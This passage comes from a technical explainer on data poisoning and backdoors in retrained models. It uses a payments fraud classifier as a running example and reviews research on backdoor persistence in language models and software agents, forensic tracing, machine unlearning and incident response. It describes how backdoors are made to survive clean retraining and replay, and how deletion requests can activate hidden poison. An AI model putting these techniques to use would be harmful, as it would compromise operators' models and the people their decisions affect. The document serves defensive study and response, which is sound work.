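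Clean inputs are therefore not enough if a poisoned model supplies the labels. But the attacker in these experiments controls the teacher's training and relabels 3% or 5% of its images. This lowered the teachers' accuracy by 1.6 to 3.6 percentage points, enough for the payments company's promotion gate to have rejected them. One version that changed only 1% of the labels kept the teacher's accuracy intact and worked 99.7% of the time, although the main tests on students used the higher rates.

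The students also learned partly from ordinary labels, and giving the teacher's answers less weight cut one backdoor's success rate from 95% to 53% but left another at 95%. A company that mixes independent labels with its model's own labels therefore can't assume that the independent ones will remove a backdoor. All these experiments used images, and none repeated the process over many generations of models, as a retraining pipeline would.

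A live payment system could help an attacker more than the experiment did in one respect. The researchers deliberately trained the student models on images without the artificial patterns, but an attacker who uses a backdoor in the fraud classifier has to send payments that contain the pattern, which the model then marks as legitimate. If the company trains on those labels before any disputes arrive, each use of the backdoor adds another poisoned row to the training data.

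### Why clean data weakens a backdoor

With a warm start, a backdoor can survive even if all the poisoned rows are gone and every new label is correct. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe the effect of one small training step on clean data with an approximation much like the one for accumulative poisoning:

$$
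L_b(\theta_{t+1}) \approx L_b(\theta_t) - \beta\, \nabla L_b(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla L_c(\theta_t)
$$

Here *L*<sub>*b*</sub> is the loss on inputs with the activation pattern, scored against the attacker's chosen answer, so a low value means the backdoor works well. *L*<sub>*c*</sub> is the loss on clean data, and θ and β are the weights and the learning rate, as before. A clean training step raises *L*<sub>*b*</sub> and weakens the backdoor if the product of the two gradients is negative, but lowers *L*<sub>*b*</sub> and strengthens the backdoor if the product is positive.

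Retraining on clean data weakens a backdoor only as a side effect, because a neural network uses many of the same weights to process ordinary inputs and the pattern that triggers the backdoor. Once the model fits the clean data well, further training hardly changes its weights, so the backdoor can stop fading before it is gone.

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, tested a setup close to a scheduled warm start. They poisoned 10% of a batch of training images once, then updated the model repeatedly on clean images, rotating or recolouring them a little more each time to imitate drift. The updates kept accuracy on clean images steady; without them, 15 rounds of rotation would have cut it from 99% to 46% on one dataset. All three types of backdoor tested gradually faded over the updates. They faded faster at higher learning rates and lasted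 longer when the poisoning was repeated.

Li and colleagues measure a backdoor's "survivability", which is the number of later updates during which its success rate stays above a chosen level, such as 50%. This measure is practical because operators can convert it into time. A backdoor that survives ten updates lasts ten days with daily retraining but ten months with monthly retraining.

Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning did not reliably remove a backdoor from a model that otherwise stayed the same. Regularly updated models may differ because they keep receiving new data. Zhan and colleagues saw a hint of this in a backdoored language model that still obeyed the attacker in 17% of tests after a long period of clean training. More training on the same data lowered the figure only to 16%, while training on new data lowered it to 2%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the run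 with new data was almost four times as long and used records of failed tasks instead of successful ones.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to last. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) reports that existing backdoors lose their effect as a model learns new tasks, but that two purpose-built ones remain effective. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that someone who builds a neural network can make it impossible for gradient descent to change it at all. An attacker who can only write to the training data can't do this, because it requires control of the network. The operator would probably also notice that retraining no longer changes the model's answers.

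### Clean fine-tuning of language models

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary backdoors with one designed to persist. The researchers put each backdoor into small language models while training the models to classify text as positive or negative. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task, followed by programming and mathematics. The table gives attack success rates.

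| Model size, in weights | Ordinary backdoor at the start | After clean data for the same task | After other tasks | Persistent backdoor after both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 100% | 70% | Under 30% | 99% |
| 1 billion | 87% | 4% | 2% | 100% |
| 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The paper's example of how ordinary backdoors fade is a fall from 100% to 70%, but that applies only to the smallest of the three models. In the other two, clean data for the same task almost eliminated the ordinary backdoor. The persistent backdoor started at 100% in all three models and barely changed.

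Cui and colleagues obtained these results with replay, a common technique that mixes data from old tasks into later training so that the model doesn't forget them. They replayed clean examples of the original task during the second round. With the largest model, the persistent backdoor's success rate was 100% with replay and 67% in a run without it. Accuracy on the original task was 88% with replay and 81% without. Replaying clean data to protect the original task seems to have also protected the backdoor that came with it.

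This is awkward for operators, because replay also has legitimate uses. However, the persistent backdoor noticeably reduced performance. After the second round, the largest model solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a clean model, so a promotion gate that tested mathematics might have stopped the backdoored model.

The attacker in this study has more control than someone who can only overwrite a training file, because the attacker trains the model before releasing it and can choose an activation pattern to suit it. Persistence may also depend on the task. Zhan and colleagues adapted the same method to software agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit code. After clean fine-tuning, its attacks still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor.

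### Clean post-training of software agents

In their main experiments, Zhan and colleagues assumed that a company adapts an outside supplier's model without knowing that it contains a backdoor. The company fine-tunes the model on successful software repairs, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The researchers tested each version on 100 tasks containing the pattern that activates the backdoor.

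| Model size, in weights | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. With 100 tests, a change of one percentage point is a single test, too few to be meaningful. In a variant where the pattern appeared at the start of the task, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but a difference of six tests is weak evidence that this training strengthens backdoors.

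Zhan and colleagues link survival to two properties of the model before clean training: how strongly it has learned the backdoor, and whether clean updates tend to reinforce or weaken it. They used this analysis to produce the strengthened versions in the last column. The explanation fits the first few training steps better than the thousands that follow, because the gradients change during training.

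In an earlier version of the experiment, the attacker's data partly overlapped with the company's. Ordinary backdoors in the two smaller models had success rates of 40% and 49% after fine-tuning, compared with 20% and 8% in the main version. The earlier version may be closer to an attack on a retraining pipeline, where each batch of data usually resembles the previous one. But the researchers didn't isolate the effect of the overlap.

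The largest model also solved only 20 of 300 standard programming tasks after the researchers added the backdoor, down from 101 before the attack. A company that compared the supplied model with the original would have good reason to reject it.

### Poison from the start of training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied an attacker with less control, who can only add documents to the web text used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, trained models with up to 4 billion weights from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned documents. They then trained each model on clean data in three further stages to make it a command-line agent.

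The activation pattern was either ordinary text that could appear naturally in a user's request or a rare string that the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. An attack counted as successful if the agent took the attacker's chosen action in at least one of 32 attempts. The results below are for the largest model and the more effective of two types of poisoned document.

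| Stage of clean training | Pattern of ordinary text | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is in any single attempt, where the final success rate was 50.9% for ordinary text and 1.8% for the rare string. Hu and colleagues argue that the 32-attempt figure is appropriate because a deployed agent may meet the pattern many times. That is reasonable if nobody notices the failed attempts.

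Tests on clean inputs showed almost no sign of the poisoning. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. At the end of training, they chose the right command slightly more often than the clean model but gave an exactly correct answer slightly less often. They almost never took the attacker's action when the trigger pattern was absent.

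The success rate with ordinary text rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The 51.9% is an average of three training runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so chance had a large effect. In one run with the rare string, the researchers cut the poison to 0.0005% of the text, and the agent still took the attacker's action on 1.4% of test prompts.

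The small amount of clean training also limits how well the experiment represents a retraining pipeline. For the largest model, the three clean stages together used only about 6% as much processor time as pretraining. Daily clean updates for a year could far exceed that share. The experiment tested only a backdoor with a fixed action, so it doesn't establish whether a more flexible one would last as well.

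### Small tabular models

Everything about poisoned rows in storage applies to the fraud classifier, but the evidence on warm starts is harder to apply. Zhan's, Hu's and Cui's teams studied language models, while Li's and Lee's teams used images. None tested scheduled warm starts of the small tree-based models that companies often use for tabular data.

The type of model probably matters a great deal, because a warm start works differently in each.

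| Model | What a warm start usually does | Likely effect of clean updates on a rare-pattern backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with regularisation | Adjusts the old weights | It fades towards zero |
| Neural network | Adjusts the old weights | It weakens, but some of it may remain |
| Boosted trees | Adds new trees to the old ones | It may hardly change |
| Random forest | Adds trees and sometimes drops old ones | It remains until enough old trees are gone |

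Li and colleagues prove that enough clean training removes a backdoor when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it has a single best solution and curves upwards around it. Neural networks don't meet this condition, but logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, does when it uses the usual form of regularisation. If regularisation shrank the weight of a feature that never appears in clean data by 1% at each daily update, the weight would halve in about 69 days. Without regularisation, clean data would never change that weight.

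Poisoning could last longest in boosted trees. When a company continues training by adding trees, the old ones usually stay unchanged. Clean rows without the activation pattern produce no errors that would lead the new trees to correct the backdoor. If an attack instead targets a whole region of payments, new thefts there would produce large errors for the new trees to correct. This reasoning follows from how boosting works, but it needs testing.

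For tree models, the evidence is limited to adding and removing poisoned data. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) describes a method for updating boosted trees without full retraining. When the researchers added poisoned rows to a clean model, the attack success rate reached 100%. Removing the influence of those rows returned the rate to the clean model's level. This required knowing which rows were poisoned, and the researchers didn't test how the rate would change if the model kept receiving clean data instead.

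*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of neural networks on tabular data. The model detects attacks in records of network traffic. It learned from four batches in sequence and kept a small store of old examples for replay. When the researchers put a backdoor into the stored examples, the backdoor attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time, while overall accuracy stayed above 97%. When they instead changed the labels of stored examples, accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%, a drop that any promotion gate should catch.

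With replay, the poison persists in both the weights and the replay store, because each update starts from the old weights and rereads the poisoned examples. The store may be much smaller than the main training file, but it needs the same protection. Turning replay off isn't a good solution, because without it the detector forgot so much that its accuracy fell to 0.52%. Ariffin and colleagues used one public dataset from 2017, so a payment model might behave differently.

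For the fraud classifier, the simplest choice is to avoid warm starts. Training a tree model on a million rows takes little compute, and starting from scratch on approved data removes any backdoor that exists only in the old weights. A company with a much larger model could retrain from scratch once a month and use warm starts in between, which would limit such a backdoor to about a month.

A company can estimate how long a backdoor would survive retraining by planting a harmless one in an isolated copy of its pipeline. It then removes the poisoned rows and runs 30 ordinary updates on clean data, testing the backdoor after each one. An attacker may design a more persistent backdoor, so a real one could last longer than the test suggests.

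## How to trace and remove poisoned data and models

A company that discovers a poisoned model can often restore an earlier version within minutes, but the altered file is still in the training-data store. The next run will read that file and produce another poisoned model, which will probably pass the promotion gate as the last one did. With daily retraining, the restored model would be replaced in less than a day. The company therefore has to stop the pipeline first, then repair both the data and the model.

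### The response in order

1. **Suspend the storage trigger and automatic promotion.** The company should also suspend any schedule or alarm that starts training. This comes first because restoring a clean file is also a write, and it would start a run before anyone had checked the rest of the data.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff pause every rule that deletes old logs or file versions, and copy both to an account that the attacker can't reach. They keep the poisoned file but block training jobs from reading it.
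3. **Find the suspicious write.** Investigators compare successive versions of the file until they find the first unexplained change, then look up who saved that version. They also check what else the same identity wrote, because the first write they find may not be the attacker's first.
4. **List everything that used the data.** Lineage records identify the models. The list should also include test sets split from the file, copies that other teams made, and any model that started from a poisoned model's weights or learned from its outputs.
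5. **Restore a model from before the write.** If the poisoned model is doing harm, the company can restore an older one provisionally before step 3 is finished, and go further back if the write turns out to be earlier.
6. **Rebuild the data.** The company starts from the last clean version and adds back the legitimate records that arrived later.
7. **Retrain from clean weights.** This means training from scratch or from a model that predates the write.
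8. **Test the new model.** The tests should include cases like the altered rows and, if investigators know it, the activation pattern.
9. **Reopen the pipeline.** The company first closes the route that the attacker used. A person should approve each new model for the first few weeks.

### Records to switch on before an attack

Most of these steps depend on records that the company was already keeping. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail by default keeps 90 days of bucket-level requests, such as a change to a bucket's access policy, but it records who read or wrote individual files only if the operator turns this on and pays extra.

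| Record | What it tells investigators | What the company must do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket-level log | Who changed the bucket's settings | Nothing for the last 90 days; save a copy to keep it longer |
| File-level log | Who wrote or read each file | Turn it on |
| File versions | What changed, and when | Turn on versioning and keep old versions long enough |
| Lineage | Which models used each version | Record it during every training run |
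| Prediction log | Which decisions each model made | Save the inputs, the output and the model version |

AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* explains that the operator has to create a trail manually to log activity on individual files. AWS suggests considering a separate account for the logs, which would also make them harder for an attacker to delete. According to AWS, the entries never appear in CloudTrail's event history, so investigators have to query the stored logs. The operator can keep these logs for as long as it wants, but a deletion rule may remove them sooner.

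Tenable's *Ensure that object-level logging for write events is enabled for S3 buckets*, a checklist item for security audits, recommends turning on this log. It notes that Tenable's scanner, Nessus, hasn't performed the check, so a clean scan doesn't mean the log is on. A busy bucket can generate thousands of log entries in a short time, but a training bucket that receives a few files a day should cost little to log. Operators on Google Cloud or Azure should check the equivalent settings.

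As a partial substitute, the EventBridge rule that starts training can also copy each event to a log, since a rule can have up to five targets, according to AWS re:Post. The log records the file version behind each run, but not the person or program that wrote it.

Even a complete file-level log may not identify the attacker. In the Brainjacked case, the log would have recorded the write under the portal's role, and investigators would have needed the portal's own web logs to find the request behind it. Old file versions are more useful than logs for cleanup because they contain the correct data.

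### A write on day 0, discovered on day 21

Suppose the payments company's data-loading program adds 10,000 new payments to the training file every day at noon. It saves the result as a new version, which starts a training run. At 9:00 on day 0, an attacker saves a copy of the file with the 160 false rows from the earlier example. The company discovers the attack at 15:00 on day 21.

The attacker's write started one run, and the daily updates on days 0 to 21 started 22 more, so the company has 23 poisoned models. The extra run on day 0 was a clue that someone could have noticed at the time. The file also has 23 poisoned versions. The attacker saved only the first, and the company's own program saved the rest when it added payments to a file that already contained the false rows. An investigator who checked only who saved the current version would therefore find nothing suspicious.

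The last clean model and the last clean file both date from noon on day −1. The company restores that model, then rebuilds the data by starting from that file and adding the 22 daily batches, about 220,000 payments. It can find the 160 false rows by comparing the day −1 file with the attacker's version, because the two differ only in those rows.

The restored model is 22 days old. If each day of age adds $100 to the daily cost, as assumed earlier, this model costs about $2,200 a day more than a fresh one, so the company has good reason to rebuild quickly. But choosing a newer model from among the 23 to save money would be a mistake.

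The choice of rollback point depends on how long the bucket keeps a version after a newer one replaces it.

| Versions kept for | Oldest version left on day 21 | Last clean version in the bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Day 7 | None |
| 30 days | Day −9 | Day −1 |
| 90 days | Day −69 | Day −1 |

With 14-day retention, the bucket deleted the clean version on day 14, a week before anyone discovered the attack. The oldest surviving version, from day 7, looks like an ordinary daily update, and comparing it with later versions shows only new payments. If the company assumed this version was clean and retrained on it, the new model would learn from the same 160 false rows.

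The model registry may still hold the clean model from day −1, so the company could restore the model. To recover the data, it would have to rebuild the file from the payment database and the banks' dispute records, or search the poisoned file for the false rows.

The company should therefore keep old versions for longer than it is likely to take to notice an attack. Fraud reports can take weeks to arrive, so 14 days is too short for this classifier. Keeping 90 daily versions of a 500 MB file takes about 45 GB, which is cheap to store.

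### Tracing a wrong prediction to the poisoned rows

If a clean version of the training file survives, investigators can compare the two versions to find the altered rows. They use tracing methods when no clean version exists or when the poison arrived as ordinary customer data. They start with a prediction they know is wrong and look for the training rows that caused it.

With a single decision tree, it is easy to trace the misjudged payment to the training rows behind it, because the payment falls in one leaf. In the worked example, that leaf holds 200 training rows, 160 of them false, and a person could read all 200 in an afternoon. With many trees, investigators could rank the training rows by how often they share a leaf with the misjudged payment.

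*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) traces a neural network's wrong prediction to the poisoned training rows that caused it. The method groups the rows by their effects on the model's weights. It then makes a copy of the model forget one group and measures the copy's loss on that prediction against the attacker's chosen answer. In a test with a simple backdoor, this loss started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the copy forgot a clean group and rose to 6.91 when it forgot a poisoned one. The method discards the clean groups and divides the rest again until only the rows responsible remain.

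Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the rows the tracing method flagged were poisoned, and it flagged at least 96.8% of the poisoned rows. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on a computer with one graphics processor. The test closest to the payments file used 600,000 malware records with 2,351 features each and took 58 minutes.

Shan and colleagues also tried influence functions, an older technique that estimates each row's contribution separately. Its precision and recall were both below 69% on a simple backdoor, and on a large image collection it hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. They attribute the poor results to poisoning being the combined effect of many rows, each of which contributes very little.

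Investigators can use their method only if they have the attacker's input, the model and the full dataset that trained it. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training data in their main backdoor tests, a far larger share than the 160 false rows in the payments file. So few rows could easily end up among thousands of harmless ones.

Later results are mixed. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly 100% precision in finding backdoor examples that made up 5% of a language model's fine-tuning data, and *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect retrieval when 1% of the training images were poisoned. But *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested several methods on backdoors that depend on a condition, and they scored from about 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for random guessing. One method's results also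 varied widely between training runs, so a company that traced a single model could get an unusually good or bad result.

Sometimes it is enough to find the batch or supplier that the poisoned data came from. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) describes a method that picked out poisoned batches when each batch was either entirely clean or entirely poisoned, but not when every batch contained both kinds of data. It might suit a warm-start pipeline that trains on one day's data at a time, but not one that shuffles the whole file. *UTrace* (2024) instead ranks the organisations that contributed data. Its main tests used ten contributors, one to four of them malicious, which resembles a company that receives dispute records from several banks.

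If investigators have no wrong prediction to start from, they have to search the whole dataset. *SCR* (2026) proposes a detector for this that works even if they don't know the type of attack or whether one took place, but it needs a small set of labelled examples known to be clean. The payments company could use its holdout set, provided the attacker couldn't write to that too.

### Machine unlearning

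Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain rows had never been in its training data. Researchers developed it mainly to delete personal data without fully retraining the model, and it seems an obvious remedy for poisoning.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di et al., 2024) tested eight unlearning methods. None removed the poison as well as retraining did, even though each method was given a complete list of the poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computing that the original training took.

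The results depended heavily on the attack. In one test of general degradation, poisoning cut an image classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. Retraining restored it to 89.2%. Continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 87.7%, but this approach typically failed against targeted attacks. Three methods, including gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned rows, reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

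Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why unlearning methods fail to remove the effects of poisoned data, both of which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned rows move the weights much further than the same number of clean rows, so undoing the change takes more computing. They also move the weights in directions that clean data hardly affects, so further training on clean data doesn't move them back. Most of the methods looked successful on the usual test of unlearning, which tries to detect whether a row was in the training data, so a company should test whether the attack itself still works.

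Investigators may not find all the poisoned data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) put a backdoor into 500 images, 1% of a training set, and tested unlearning methods with only some of those images identified. Even when a model was retrained from scratch without 80% of the poisoned images, the remaining 100 were enough to recreate the backdoor.

The fraud classifier has the same threshold. If investigators find and remove 128 of the 160 false rows, 32 remain in the leaf with the 40 clean ones. The estimated probability of fraud is then 36/72, or 0.50. The company blocks only payments above 0.50, so the attack still works. Removing one more false row raises the estimate to 36/71, or about 0.51, and the company blocks the payment.

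Selective Synaptic Dampening did better with incomplete information. It weakens the weights that matter far more to the known poison than to the other data. The method removed Goel's backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images identified, but it lowered accuracy by 8.9 percentage points on one dataset and failed completely when the attack swapped labels between two classes. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%, which is still more than the payments company's promotion gate allows.

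Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain why each method tends to work only on certain attacks. A backdoor may depend on a few weights that a method can find and weaken, while the effects of random false labels are spread across the network. REM adds new neurons, redirects the influence of the corrupted data into them, and then switches them off. It performed well on both kinds of corruption when 10% to 100% of the bad data had been identified, but only in small image classifiers.

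More careful use of older methods may also help. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies gradient ascent to a model that summarises text, with very small steps and regular checks that undo the latest changes if quality drops too far. Unlearning about 1,000 examples took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor and barely affected the summaries. *Position* (2026) still argues that unlearning often fails to remove the effects of poisoning, but it relies on the study by Pawelczyk and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence.

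An attacker can also exploit the clean-up. *Hidden Poison* describes an attacker who plants poisoned rows along with others that cancel their effect, then asks the company to delete the second group, which activates the poison. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) reports a similar result for backdoors with several unlearning methods. The payments company should therefore remove or recheck everything from the attacker's source, including rows that look harmless.

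### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Computing cost | What the company must know | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | One complete training run | Which data is clean | High if no poison remains in the data |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Usually a small part of a full run | Which data is clean | Low, because some of a backdoor may survive |
| Unlearning | Up to 10% of a full run in the main study | At least some of the poisoned rows | Low, and it varies with the attack and the method |

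Full retraining is the best choice for the fraud classifier, which is cheap to train. Retraining a large language model after every incident could be too expensive. A company that saved the model's weights before the poisoned data arrived can restart from those weights and repeat only the later training on clean data. This should give about the same assurance as full retraining at a much lower cost.

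Without such a copy, fine-tuning or unlearning is a reasonable temporary measure if the company also restricts what the model can do. Investigators will have difficulty confirming that either has worked unless they know the activation pattern.

### Decisions the poisoned model has already made

Retraining doesn't correct past decisions. Between day 0 and day 21, the poisoned models classified about 210,000 payments. The company should run all of them through the rebuilt model and list those whose classification changes. If 200 of every 100,000 change, as in the earlier example, the list will have about 420 payments.

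Reviewers should start with payments that resemble the false rows or contain the activation pattern. At the usual rate of 40 per million, only about eight ordinary payments would fall in the region the attacker targeted, plus any that the attacker made. Reviewers should then check the other accepted payments that the rebuilt model would block, and the blocked payments that it would accept. The review requires the prediction log, because the company can't repeat the decisions without the original inputs.

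The company should tell cardholders and their banks about any thefts it finds, and tell customers and merchants if it wrongly blocked their payments. Other teams that copied the training file or used the model's scores need the dates and the affected versions. If the false rows came through a bank's feed, the company should tell that bank too, because other companies may have received the same records.

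Legal duties vary by country. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, unauthorised alteration of personal data can be a reportable breach even if nobody stole the data, and the company normally has 72 hours after learning of it to notify the regulator. Lawyers should therefore join the response on the first day, before investigators have finished tracing the poisoned data.

Before adding the payments from days 0 to 21 to the rebuilt file, the company should also remove any label based only on a poisoned model's decision.
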